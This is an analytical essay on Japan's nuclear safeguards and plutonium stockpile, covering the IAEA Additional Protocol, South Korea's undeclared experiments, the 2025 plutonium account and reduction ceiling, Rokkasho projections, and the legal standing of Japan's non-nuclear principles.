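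Environmental sampling makes a short visit much more useful. The Nuclear Regulation Authority explains that even a very well sealed plant releases traces of the material inside it. Inspectors can collect these traces by wiping surfaces. A laboratory then analyses single particles, which may show that someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium in a room, even if the equipment was removed long ago. A Japanese laboratory has belonged to the IAEA's network for this work since 2003. The IAEA may also sample across a wide area, but only after its governing board has approved the method.

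### Why Japan moved early

Before it signed an Additional Protocol, Japan proposed practising the protocol's new visits with the IAEA. *Implementation of the Additional Protocol in Japan*, by Ogawa of Japan's safeguards office, describes the trial, which ran from March 1998 to December 1999 at two research centres, Tokai and Oarai. Japan signed its protocol on 4 December 1998, and it took effect on 16 December 1999. Japan was the eighth country to ratify one and the first with operating power reactors.

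Japan's official explanation is that it wanted to be open. *Working Paper submitted by Japan* (2003), written for an NPT meeting, presents the protocol as evidence that Japan "has no intent to possess nuclear weapons". It also argues that a state with more advanced nuclear technology should be more transparent.

In a related account, the protocol was a response to damaged trust. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Review and Analysis of Japan's efforts to Ensure Nuclear Non-proliferation* describes it as part of a long effort to win confidence in Japan's peaceful purposes. Its timeline for the 1990s includes the plutonium stuck in the Tokai glove boxes, a sodium leak at the Monju reactor in 1995 and an explosion at Tokai in 1997. The agency owns plutonium plants and has an interest in this flattering account, but the timing of these events is consistent with it.

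Rosenthal and colleagues found from the negotiating records that Japan's and Germany's acceptance of the Additional Protocol depended on what the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would accept, although the treaty did not oblige those states to accept anything. At the end of the talks Japan said it attached great importance to "a certain degree of parallelism" between the two groups. The United States offered to accept the whole text except where national security was at stake. China and Russia made narrower offers that left out complementary access.

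Japan could also hope for fewer routine inspections. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, cites an estimate that Japan accounted for 20–30% of all IAEA inspection activity. During the talks, Japan and other states insisted on keeping a reference to the "efficiency" of safeguards, which many governments understood to be about cost.

The bargain with the nuclear powers helps explain why Japan accepted the text in 1997, but not why it brought its own protocol into force so quickly. At a December 2002 conference in Tokyo's series on safeguards, three years after Japan's protocol took effect, participants were still urging the remaining nuclear-weapon states and members of the European Union to ratify theirs. Japan's wish to be trusted and its hope for lighter inspections explain the speed better, and it could have had both motives.

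Japan's motives for adopting the Additional Protocol early matter less to a foreign government than whether Japan would have done so with something to hide. Early adoption is some evidence against a hidden programme in the late 1990s, because a government with a secret enrichment plant would have had good reason to stall. It is almost no evidence against hedging, since a government hedging with fully declared plants and plutonium would have had little to lose and might have welcomed the goodwill.

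### What "no indication" means

Every year the IAEA combines a country's declarations with its own inspection results, environmental samples, published information and anything other governments pass on. It looks for inconsistencies, such as research that would make little sense in the declared programme. If something looks odd, it must let the country explain before drawing a conclusion.

For a country with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no indication that anyone diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. For a country without a protocol, the IAEA can draw a conclusion only about declared material.

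Only 75 of the 138 states with both agreements in force received the broader conclusion for 2025, according to a June 2026 note by the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The IAEA was still evaluating the other 63 for undeclared activity, which is not an accusation against them. Morocco first received the conclusion only for 2024, the IAEA reported. Japan's first, for 2003, came about four years after its protocol took effect.

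"No indication" means that the IAEA looked and found nothing it could not explain. This finding is more reassuring if the search was likely to detect any secret programme, but the IAEA publishes no estimate of that likelihood.

Japan's 23 consecutive annual conclusions, for 2003 to 2025, provide less reassurance than they may seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that the IAEA had a 10% chance each year of discovering a certain secret plant. If each year's chance were independent, a plant that operated throughout would have had about a 9% chance (0.9^23) of escaping discovery. But if the plant were in a place that nobody thought to examine, it would escape every time. The real situation lies between these cases, because new tips, staff and methods give the IAEA some fresh chances while old blind spots can persist.

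The IAEA made 25 complementary access visits in Japan in 2025, the same number as in 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Japanese safeguards staff spent 40 person-days on them. About 300 facilities and other places in Japan held nuclear material under safeguards. If the visits were spread evenly among them, each would get one about every 12 years, but the IAEA doesn't choose evenly, and some visits are to places with no nuclear material. The protocol forbids the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" checking everything Japan declares. The visits work more like a tax office's spot checks, which deter cheating because nobody knows who will be checked next.

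Between November 2000 and the end of 2018, the IAEA made 455 complementary accesses in Japan. About 90% were general checks for undeclared material or activity rather than responses to suspicion. The sites included universities, fuel manufacturers and power stations.

Inspectors carried out 89 design verifications in 2025, ten more than the year before. These checks can also reveal undeclared activity, because a government might hide new equipment inside a plant that inspectors already know. In Iraq, access to one building had done little to help inspectors find undeclared activity next door.

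Japan also volunteers some information. Its safeguards office sends the IAEA weekly English abstracts of Japanese news articles on nuclear matters and monthly abstracts of scientific papers, and translates whole articles on request. This is useful to an agency with few readers of Japanese, though Japanese officials choose which articles and papers to include.

### Fewer routine inspections

A country with the broader conclusion can qualify for integrated safeguards, in which the IAEA plans its ordinary inspections and its search for undeclared activity as one system. Used fuel, for example, can't be used in a bomb until someone reprocesses it. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can check the used fuel at power stations less often.

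Japan was the first country with a large nuclear industry to enter this system. The IAEA started with ordinary reactors and used-fuel stores in 2004, added the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 2008 and covered every facility by January 2011. The agency saved the most effort at ordinary reactors and uranium fuel factories. Since 2017 it has followed an approach designed for Japan as a whole.

In return, the IAEA makes more inspections at random and at short notice. At some plants, the operator regularly submits operating data to an electronic "mailbox" before it knows whether inspectors are coming, so it cannot adjust the figures to suit a visit.

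Surprise can make up for fewer visits. Suppose someone needs 30 days for illicit work at a plant and could clear away every trace before an announced inspection. Announced inspections would never catch the work, but four surprise visits on random days of the year would have a 29% chance of catching it in progress. If the work took 180 days, the chance would be 93%.

Whether the change weakens reassurance depends on how much one trusts the broader conclusion. If that conclusion were wrong, the IAEA would have missed a secret plant and would also be making fewer checks on the material that could supply it. Lyman's complaint about neglecting basic accounting applies most strongly here. For Japan the practical loss is probably small, because a government with 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country would have little reason to start with used fuel from a power station.

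The loss of reassurance may be greater for governments that did not already trust Japan, because they see the IAEA relaxing some checks based on a judgement they cannot examine. In 2026, China demanded stricter inspection of Japan.

### What South Korea's protocol brought out

South Korea offers a test of the protocol in a country that had unreported nuclear activities. It signed the protocol in June 1999, about six months after Japan, but did not bring it into force until February 2004. Over the following months, the IAEA learned of several activities that South Korea should have reported years earlier. The table draws on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

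| Undeclared work | When | Scale | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979–81 | 700 g of natural uranium, barely enriched | The IAEA asked about published information in 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | Fuel containing about 0.7 g of plutonium | IAEA samples in 1997 and later; South Korea confirmed it in March 2004 |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | Partly through inspections in 2004 |
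| Laser enrichment of uranium | 2000 | 0.2 g, enriched to 10% on average | South Korea disclosed it with its first protocol declaration in August 2004 |

The protocol deserves most credit for exposing the laser work. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors got in once the protocol was in force, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It kept denying that the laser programme had used nuclear material until the August disclosure. The government told the IAEA that it had learned of the experiments only in June. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the research institute had thought it could conceal them because the amount of material was so small. Having to prepare a full declaration probably led officials to ask their scientists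 questions they had not asked before.

Sampling, which the IAEA was already using at declared facilities, played a larger part in exposing the plutonium experiment. In 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul. The method was new, and the IAEA treated the result with caution. It raised the matter with South Korea in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged the experiment only after later samples confirmed the finding.

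The sensitivity was remarkable, since 0.7 g is less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity and far too little for plutonium accounts to reveal at a large plant. But South Korea did not acknowledge the work until 22 years after doing it, more than six years after the first particles were found. By then it had dismantled several laboratories, and the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal they had made.

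The IAEA's governing board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no indication the experiments had continued.

A signature seems to be weak evidence of a clean record, since South Korean scientists carried out the laser enrichment some months after their government signed the protocol. Japan's record is stronger because it brought its protocol into force within about a year of signing and has since had more than two decades of visits. Even so, the South Korean case is a reason not to assume too quickly that a friendly, cooperative government knows everything its laboratories have done.

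### Weapons work and future decisions

The protocol is best suited to finding secret work with nuclear material, especially at enrichment and reprocessing plants, which most countries would need to build before they could make a bomb. Japan already has declared plants of both types and a large stock of separated plutonium. It would still lack a weapon to put the plutonium in, and inspectors have much less evidence to help them detect work on one.

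Engineers can design a warhead on computers and test its explosives and electronics without any nuclear material. The protocol's research declarations cover the nuclear fuel cycle, and its equipment lists leave out both items for building weapons and "dual-use" items, which have nuclear and other uses. The IAEA can ask to take samples at an undeclared workshop if it has a question about the place, but a team practising with a non-nuclear substitute for plutonium would leave no nuclear particles.

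A leaked document or a tip from another government might still expose such work, and the traces would become easier to detect once the work involved real plutonium. Until then, Japan could shorten its breakout time considerably without doing anything the protocol is designed to detect. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but the broader conclusion adds little assurance that it hasn't.

The conclusion also covers only a year that has already ended, and the statement for 2025 came out in June 2026. Japan does give the IAEA its approved ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle, which help it judge whether new construction fits the declared programme. But the plans cannot show what a later cabinet would decide if it lost faith in American protection, because a government keeping the option of a bomb could honestly submit the same ones.

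## Published plutonium accounts and the promise to hold no surplus

The IAEA bases its yearly conclusion about Japan on confidential reports and inspection results, so other governments cannot reproduce it. Since 1994, Japan has also published a yearly account of its separated plutonium, and it promises not to possess plutonium "without specific purposes". Anyone can check the account's arithmetic, but it has proved much harder to test whether Japan is keeping the promise.

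### The nine-country guidelines

In February 1994, nine countries with an interest in civil plutonium began to discuss common rules. They were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. They adopted their Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium in December 1997, and the IAEA circulated them as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998). Each government wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to follow the guidelines, which are not a treaty.

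The guidelines cover the guarding, accounting and export of plutonium. For example, before a large enough shipment of separated plutonium, the recipient must certify where it is going, what it is for and when it will be used. The guidelines are much weaker on the size of stocks, where governments need only take into account "the importance of balancing supply and demand", with an allowance for "reasonable working stocks". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's working group pointed out that the guidelines do not mention reducing stocks.

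Each government also promised to publish two sets of figures every year. One covers separated plutonium in four categories, rounded to the nearest 100 kg, and the other estimates the plutonium in used fuel, rounded to the nearest tonne. Since 100 kg is more than 12 significant quantities, these figures are too coarse to reveal the loss of enough material for one bomb. The IAEA circulates them to its members, but the guidelines give it no role in checking them.

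Each country's total covers the plutonium held on its territory. At the end of 2024, Britain had 140.9 tonnes, France 113.7, Russia 66.1, the United States 49.4 and Japan 8.6, according to the Cabinet Office. The British and French totals include plutonium owned by Japanese utilities, which appears on Japan's form only as a note. Britain and France must also declare how much of the plutonium they hold is foreign-owned. Outsiders can therefore roughly check Japan's overseas figures, because Japan could not badly misstate them without contradicting another government.

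China has stopped reporting its civil plutonium. It first reported separated civil plutonium for the end of 2010, when it had 13.8 kg, and the amount grew to 40.9 kg by the end of 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. China sent the 2016 figure in September 2017, in a letter that the IAEA published as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). The panel found no declarations for 2017 to 2023, and the Cabinet Office lists China as "unreported" for 2024.

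A single missing year may mean little, since the United States was also missing from the Cabinet Office's comparison for 2023 but was back for 2024. China's eight missing years in a row matter more, especially since the Sasakawa group noted in 2019 that China was building a commercial-scale reprocessing plant. The guidelines set no penalty for countries that stop reporting. China already has nuclear weapons, so its civil stock raises different worries from Japan's, but its failure to publish its own figures weakens its position when it uses Japan's to criticize Japan.

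### The account for 2025

Japan's account is more detailed than the guidelines require. It gives amounts in kilograms, lists reactor fuel by power company, divides the overseas stock between Britain and France, and shows how much of the plutonium is fissile (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241). It also shows how the stock in Japan changed during the year.

| Separated plutonium in Japan, 2025 | Kilograms |
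|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 8,634 |
| Arrived from France in MOX fuel | +1,283 |
| Separated from used fuel | 0 |
| Loaded into reactors and irradiated | 0 |
| Moved into waste, less amounts moved back | −0.1 |
| Radioactive decay | −2.3 |
| MUF at the reprocessing plants | −3.2 |
| MUF at the Tokai fuel plant | +0.5 |
| **Stock at the end of the year** | **9,911** |

The lines add up to slightly more than 9,911 kg because the Cabinet Office rounds its totals. A minus sign in the MUF figures means that operators found less material than their books showed, which is the reverse of the usual convention. The reprocessing plants were therefore 3.2 kg short, and the fuel plant had half a kilogram more than recorded.

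The shortfall of 3.2 kg probably has an innocent explanation. It is less than half a significant quantity and less than 0.1 per cent of the plutonium at the reprocessing plants. In the previous year, those plants had a surplus of 0.3 kg, according to *The Status Report of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2025) from Japan's Cabinet Office. But readers cannot judge the shortfall as an inspector would, because the account gives no measurement error to compare it with. The account also combines the figures for the plants at Tokai and Rokkasho, so a surplus at one could offset a shortfall at the other.

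Almost all of the year's change came from one delivery. In November 2025, 32 assemblies of MOX fuel left France for Kansai Electric's Takahama power station. Each contained about 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities. The delivery raised the stock in Japan by 15%, although Japan had separated no plutonium. Japan must bring its overseas plutonium home before using it in its own reactors, so working to reduce the total can temporarily increase the stock in Japan, which worries its neighbours most.

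The overseas stock fell by 1,311 kg, from 35,792 kg to 34,481 kg. The delivery accounts for 1,283 kg of the drop. Of the remaining 28 kg, about 20 kg was from the stock in Britain, which shipped nothing to Japan, and 8 kg was from the stock in France.

According to its notes, the Cabinet Office reduces its figure for plutonium stored at overseas reprocessing plants to account for radioactive decay. Most of the loss comes from plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.35 years, so about 4.7% of it decays into another element each year. Plutonium-239, with a half-life of 24,110 years, barely changes.

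The account's figures for fissile plutonium are consistent with this explanation. Fissile plutonium abroad fell by 863 kg, and the delivery contained 834 kg of it, which leaves a difference of 29 kg. Allowing for rounding, all of the unexplained loss was therefore fissile, as expected from the decay of plutonium-241. If someone had removed 28 kg of the ordinary mixture, only about 18 kg would have been fissile.

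The check shows that the figures are consistent, though an official who invented them could have used the same decay formula. The stock in France shrank by 18 kg in 2024, when France shipped nothing to Japan. That is more than twice the unexplained loss in 2025, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Some plutonium may have moved from the reprocessing plant's store to the fuel factory, and the Cabinet Office's note does not say that it subtracts decay for plutonium there. But the delivery was less than a tenth of the French stock, so this seems too small to explain the whole difference.

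Japan's total stock of separated plutonium, at home and abroad, fell by 34 kg during 2025. None of the reduction came from using plutonium as fuel.

### What outsiders can check

Publication lets people with no access to Japan's plants find mistakes in the accounts, as Masafumi Takubo did in 2014. Takubo, a member of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, noticed that Japan's accounts for the end of 2011 and 2012 had left out 640 kg of plutonium, about 80 significant quantities. The panel described his finding in *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014).

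The plutonium was in fresh MOX fuel that workers loaded into the third reactor at Genkai, in southern Japan, between 9 and 12 March 2011. The Fukushima disaster began during the loading, and the reactor did not restart. The fuel stayed in the core, unused, until March 2013. An official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission told The Japan Times (2014) that fuel in the idle reactor was exempt from the reporting requirement. In September 2014, The Japan Times (2014) reported that officials had argued that fuel inside a reactor counted as "being used".

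This was a poor defence. The guidelines call for reporting plutonium in unirradiated fuel at reactor sites, which included the Genkai fuel. The defence also missed the reason for counting fresh fuel separately, which is that fresh fuel lacks the protective radiation of used fuel.

Japan included the 640 kg in its next account, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014). Its form for the IAEA now specifies that the figure for fresh fuel includes fuel loaded into a reactor but not yet used. Japan had left the fuel out of its public figures, but there is no sign that inspectors had lost track of it. Still, the omission shows that officials could publish a wrong figure for two years without the IAEA publicly correcting it.

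An outsider's chance of finding such an error depends on how detailed the account is. Hajime Matsukubo of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, complains that the government has made the account less informative. Matsukubo explains in *Reference Material* that the commission used to list plutonium by facility and stage of processing. Since the account for 2022, it has combined the holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited at Rokkasho with those of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

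The center, known as CNIC, has compared the old and new figures. The accounts for the end of 2021 listed 3,602 kg held by Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited at its reprocessing plant and 192 kg held by the agency, and showed how much was in nitrate solution and how much was oxide powder. The accounts for the end of 2022 gave only a combined figure of 3,793 kg of "MOX powder, etc."

The Cabinet Office correctly says that its account is more detailed than the guidelines require, but it is less detailed than Japan's earlier accounts. The missing detail has mattered little so far, because neither plant is separating plutonium and the stocks hardly change. But Matsukubo expects the account to become more obscure once Rokkasho starts, and that seems right. The amount of plutonium still in solution would then help outsiders see whether material was moving through the plant or piling up inside it.

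A published account is weak evidence on its own that nobody has diverted plutonium, because a cheating government could publish false figures. It becomes stronger when others hold information that might contradict it. The IAEA has Japan's confidential reports and its own measurements, Britain and France publish how much foreign-owned plutonium they hold, and reactor operators announce when they load fuel. A false account would have to be consistent with all of this information.

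Safeguards inspectors can confirm that 9.9 tonnes of plutonium are in peaceful use without considering whether Japan needs that much. Published totals let other governments and Japanese citizens ask that question and compare the answer with Japan's promises.

### From no surplus to a ceiling

The promise not to hold surplus plutonium depends on the definition of surplus, which the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Basic Principles for the Utilization of Plutonium in Japan* (2003) gives as "plutonium for no specific purpose". To make the purposes clearer before Rokkasho began to produce large amounts, the commission told power companies to publish a plan every year before separating any plutonium. Each plan had to state how much plutonium the company owned, how much it would use and where, roughly when use would start and how long it would take. The commission would then check whether the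 plan was valid.

By 2018, reactors that could burn MOX fuel were restarting slowly after Fukushima, and Japan's plutonium stock stood at about 47 tonnes. The Associated Press (2018) wrote that the promise to hold no surplus "increasingly sounds empty" and linked a new push to reduce the stock to pressure from Washington. On 31 July that year, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission issued *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018), which added commitments that Japan would reduce its stock and that the stock was "not to increase from the current level".

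To achieve this, the government would approve only as much reprocessing as reactors needed for MOX fuel and would tell operators to keep working stocks to a minimum. Power companies would help one another use the plutonium held abroad. For research plutonium with no immediate use, the government would consider every option, including disposal. It would also encourage more storage for used fuel, so that companies would not have to reprocess because their storage pools were full.

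In *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile*, Suzuki and Takubo (2018) welcomed the policy but doubted that it would guarantee a reduction. The economy ministry could limit how fast Rokkasho separated plutonium, but the government had no legal power to make companies burn it. The commission also had not said how large a "minimum" working stock could be. The Associated Press similarly criticized the policy, in *Japan pledges to reduce plutonium, but doesn't say how*, for having no timetable or targets.

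Even so, the ceiling was an improvement, because anyone can compare it with the published total, which was about 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017.

| Date | In Japan (tonnes) | Abroad (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012, as first published | 9.3 | 34.9 | 44.2 |
| End of 2013 | 10.8 | 36.3 | 47.1 |
| End of 2017 | 10.5 | 36.7 | 47.3 |
| End of 2020 | 8.9 | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| End of 2022 | 9.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
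| End of 2023 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 44.5 |
| End of 2025 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 44.4 |
| March 2027, planned | | | 43.7 |
| March 2028, planned | | | 43.6 |
| March 2029, planned | | | Up to 45.0 |

Japan has kept to the ceiling so far, and its stock is almost 3 tonnes smaller than when it made the commitment. Part of the reduction came from using plutonium in reactors. By CNIC's figures, Japanese reactors irradiated 1,458 kg between 2021 and 2023 but none in 2024 or 2025, when the reduction stalled.

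Most of the reduction since 2017 has been abroad, where the stock fell by 2.2 tonnes, compared with 0.6 tonnes in Japan. A hedging government could easily accept this, because it cannot immediately use plutonium held abroad.

The total can also rise for reasons that have little to do with Japanese reactors. In 2013 it rose by 2.9 tonnes. Correcting the Genkai error added 0.64 tonnes, and Japan's holdings in Britain grew by almost 3 tonnes, partly because Japan took ownership of 650 kg of German plutonium there in a swap. In 2017 Britain assigned Japan another 393 kg, although it had already finished reprocessing Japan's used fuel, according to CNIC's *Reference material*.

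### What happens when Rokkasho starts

The ceiling will be harder to keep once Rokkasho starts. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) reviewed the companies' latest plans in March. The companies intend to use about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in each of fiscal 2026 and 2027, and none in fiscal 2028. Rokkasho would separate up to 0.6 tonnes in fiscal 2027 and up to 1.4 tonnes in fiscal 2028. The stock would then be up to 45.0 tonnes in March 2029 and rising, but still at least 2.3 tonnes below the ceiling.

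The commission's review stops there, but the operator plans to separate 3.2 tonnes at Rokkasho in fiscal 2030. If the plant separates between 1.4 and 3.2 tonnes in fiscal 2029 and reactors go on using 0.7 tonnes a year, the stock would reach 48 to 50 tonnes by March 2031, which would exceed the ceiling. If reactors used 2 tonnes a year instead, about the most that Suzuki and Takubo thought the four reactors licensed for MOX fuel could burn, the stock would be between 45.6 and 47.4 tonnes, and Japan could just about keep its commitment.

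The commission says that the stock will increase only temporarily. The operators estimate that plutonium separated at Rokkasho will take about four years to reach a power station as finished fuel. In a steadily running system, the amount waiting on the way is easy to estimate:

plutonium waiting = plutonium separated each year × years before use

At 3.2 tonnes a year, a four-year wait would keep about 13 tonnes of plutonium in the system. At 6.6 tonnes a year, the utilities' figure for full capacity, it would keep about 26 tonnes, more than two and a half times the stock now in Japan. The wait might shorten once the MOX plant was running smoothly, since the plant's late opening probably adds to the first delay. But even a two-year wait at full capacity would keep about 13 tonnes in the system at all times, enough for more than 1,600 bombs, although each kilogram would have a purpose and might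 be used on time.

The number of reactors also limits how much plutonium Japan can use. The Sasakawa group cited a calculation that, with Rokkasho running, Japan would need at least 13 reactors burning MOX fuel to reduce its stock by much. It has four in operation. New reactors are unlikely to help soon. The government's target, set in July, is to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

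The government could still stay under the ceiling by refusing to let Rokkasho run as planned. That would be a good test of its priorities, because it would be holding back a plant that has taken more than 30 years to build. If the plant is late again, as seems likely, Japan will keep its promise for now without having to make that choice.

### Can a "specified purpose" ever fail?

Anyone can see when a ceiling of 47.3 tonnes has been broken. A breach of the older promise to hold no surplus is harder to identify, because almost any plutonium has a purpose if its owner says that it will one day become fuel. The 2003 rules called for amounts, places and dates to make the promise more definite, but they also called for companies to revise their plans when circumstances changed. A company that misses a date can therefore publish a new one, and the plutonium never becomes surplus.

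The stock in Britain, nearly half of the total, is the clearest example. The Cabinet Office describes all overseas plutonium as material for MOX fuel, but Suzuki and Takubo noted in 2018 that Britain had no factory to make this fuel. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority had offered to take over foreign-owned plutonium, which would also have avoided the risks of shipping it. Suzuki and Takubo thought this would suit both countries. At the end of 2025, Japan still owned slightly more plutonium in Britain than it had in 2017.

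Japan's plutonium in France has a more believable purpose, because France does turn it into fuel. Suzuki and Takubo expected Japanese reactors to use it up in about ten years, but in the eight years to the end of 2025, the stock fell only from 15.5 to 12.8 tonnes. At that pace, the rest would last almost 40 years.

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's plan lists the amount of research plutonium it will use as "undecided" for each year to fiscal 2028, because its experimental reactor Joyo is still waiting for regulatory approval. The Tokai fuel plant, the fast reactors and the agency's research facilities hold about 4.4 tonnes, or 45% of the plutonium in Japan.

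The commission accepted the power companies' plan for fiscal 2026 as "a reasonable outlook at this stage". It also seems to see the weakness, because it asked companies to plan further ahead, separate their figures for home and abroad, and explain how they intend to turn their plutonium into fuel. Better plans would be easier to check against events, but they would still not set a limit on how late a plan can run before the plutonium counts as surplus.

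The Sasakawa group suggested several definitions of excess plutonium. One would treat plutonium as excess if nobody had a plan to use it within about three years. Current plans cover only 1.4 tonnes, so the other 43.0 tonnes, or 97% of the stock, would be excess by that test. This is a severe standard, since a working fuel programme needs some plutonium on hand. The group preferred to count only what exceeded "reasonable working stocks", a level the Japanese government would set after hearing from IAEA experts.

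It then proposed that Japan place the excess in IAEA custody. Japan would get plutonium back once it had a confirmed plan for using it, and would limit reprocessing until the excess was gone. A group of experts set up jointly with the IAEA could assess the plans. A suspicious neighbour would learn much more from this than from a new use plan every year, because a hedging government gives up almost nothing by publishing one. The Cabinet Office's account for 2025, published seven years after the proposal, lists no plutonium in IAEA custody.

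## The non-nuclear principles and the domestic obstacles to a bomb

Inspections and published accounts do not prevent a Japanese government from deciding later that it wants nuclear weapons. It would then have to get past Japanese law, a treaty, a promise that most voters support, and the people who run the country's nuclear plants.

Japan's non-nuclear promise is the best known of the domestic obstacles to a bomb. On 11 December 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told a parliamentary committee that Japan would follow three principles. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Three Non-Nuclear Principles* lists them as not possessing nuclear weapons, not producing them and not permitting their introduction into the country. In late 2026 the government of Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, was considering a written exception to the third principle.

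### What each commitment forbids and who could change it

| Commitment | Effect on a Japanese bomb | Legal force | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Basic Act (1955) | Forbids it | Statute | The Diet, Japan's parliament, by an ordinary vote |
| NPT (ratified 1976) | Forbids it | Treaty | The government, by withdrawing with three months' notice |
| Three non-nuclear principles (1967) | Rule it out, along with other countries' nuclear weapons in Japan | Policy, backed by Diet resolutions | The cabinet, at a political cost |
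| Constitution (1947) | Does not forbid it, as the government reads the text | Supreme law | Two-thirds of each house and a referendum, though a cabinet can change its own reading |

The clearest ban on nuclear weapons in Japanese law is Article 2 of the *Atomic Energy Basic Act* (1955), which limits the use of nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. A majority in each house of the Diet could amend the Act, and if the upper house refused, a two-thirds vote in the lower house could override the refusal.

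The Diet has already changed this article once without much notice. In June 2012 lawmakers added a reference to national security through an appendix to a bill that set up a new nuclear regulator. Arms Control Law's *Japan's Nuclear Law and National Security* (2012) reports that the media apparently missed the clause for some time, and that it then caused controversy in Japan and the region. The current text keeps the limit to peaceful purposes, so it doesn't permit a bomb, and it mentions national security only as something that nuclear safety should contribute to. An amendment permitting a bomb would be much harder to pass unnoticed.

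Japan's constitution is a weaker barrier to a bomb than its reputation suggests. Article 9 renounces war and the maintenance of "war potential". Since the 1950s, Japanese governments have read it as allowing the minimum force necessary for self-defence, and held that nuclear weapons within that minimum would not be unconstitutional. The cabinet repeated this view in 2016, adding that Japan forgoes such weapons as a matter of policy, statute and treaty. A government that wanted a bomb would therefore not need to amend the constitution, which is the most difficult legal procedure Japan has.

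The NPT lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but the member must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Japan's constitution requires the Diet to approve treaties but does not mention leaving them, and in 2019 Japan left the international whaling convention on a cabinet decision. A cabinet might therefore claim the power to leave the NPT. Three months is much longer than the one to three weeks the IAEA assumes it takes to turn separated plutonium into bomb parts, but shorter than most estimates of Japan's breakout time. If Japan waited for the notice period to end before starting work, other governments would probably have time to respond.

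The three principles have never become law. They were only government policy until 24 November 1971, when the House of Representatives adopted a resolution supporting them (Japan Press, *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*). In April 1976, shortly before Japan ratified the NPT, the house's foreign affairs committee called on the government to follow them "under all circumstances" (Kuramitsu, 2026, *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*). But no court could enforce these resolutions against a cabinet.

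Politicians disagree about whether a cabinet may depart from the principles alone. In the lower house's budget committee on 14 October 2026, the opposition member Shinichi Isa argued that neither a prime minister's judgement nor a cabinet decision could overturn them. Takaichi replied that her government upheld them "as a policy", but that the wording was open to discussion, according to 日本時事新聞's *公明・伊佐氏、非核三原則「持ち込ませず」の見直し論ただす* (2026). The anti-nuclear campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約への参加こそ、非核三原則を守る道*, objects that the Diet has reaffirmed the principles unanimously since 1971 and that a single cabinet should not change them without a debate there. Isa and Kawasaki have a good case about political legitimacy, but Takaichi's legal position is stronger. Nihon Hidankyo, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning organisation of atomic bomb survivors, wants to give the principles legal force by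 making them a statute.

The non-nuclear principles give a foreign government worried about a Japanese bomb little reassurance beyond the NPT, which already forbids Japan to make or acquire one. Only the ban on allowing nuclear weapons into Japan goes beyond the treaty, but it is not written into statute, and it is the one principle that Japanese governments have broken.

### Nuclear-armed ships and secret studies

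American ships had been carrying nuclear weapons through Japan since 1953. When the two countries renegotiated their security treaty in 1960, they agreed that the United States would consult Japan before making major changes to its military equipment there. Kuramitsu describes how Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi and President Dwight Eisenhower secretly agreed that this duty would not cover nuclear weapons in transit. The United States would neither confirm nor deny what any ship carried. Because the United States never asked for permission, the Japanese government could tell the public that it had not approved the entry of any nuclear weapons.

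Sato announced the third principle seven years after a secret understanding that contradicted it. In 1969 he made a secret deal with President Richard Nixon that could allow American nuclear weapons back into Okinawa in an extreme emergency after the islands returned to Japanese rule. The Japan Times (2017) reported that a declassified American document confirmed Japan's official consent, which its leaders had given while telling the public that no nuclear weapons would enter Okinawa.

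Nuclear-capable American ships visited Japan regularly until 1992, when the United States finished removing nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Edwin Reischauer, a former American ambassador, said publicly in 1981 that such visits took place, but the Japanese government denied it. In 2010, after a change of ruling party, a panel appointed by Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada finally confirmed that a tacit understanding had existed.

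The two governments interpreted "introduction" differently. The United States took it to mean placing or installing weapons on Japanese territory, so in its view port calls by nuclear-armed ships never broke the rule. The Japanese public understood the term more strictly, and Japanese governments chose not to correct that impression.

Sato also looked into a Japanese bomb. Between 1968 and 1970, a research office attached to his cabinet had a group of scholars study the question in secret. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun disclosed their two-part report in 1994. The scholars found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs but advised against doing so. They reasoned that Japan would be very vulnerable in a nuclear exchange because its people and industry were crowded into a few cities, and that a bomb would alarm its neighbours, damage relations with Washington and divide the public.

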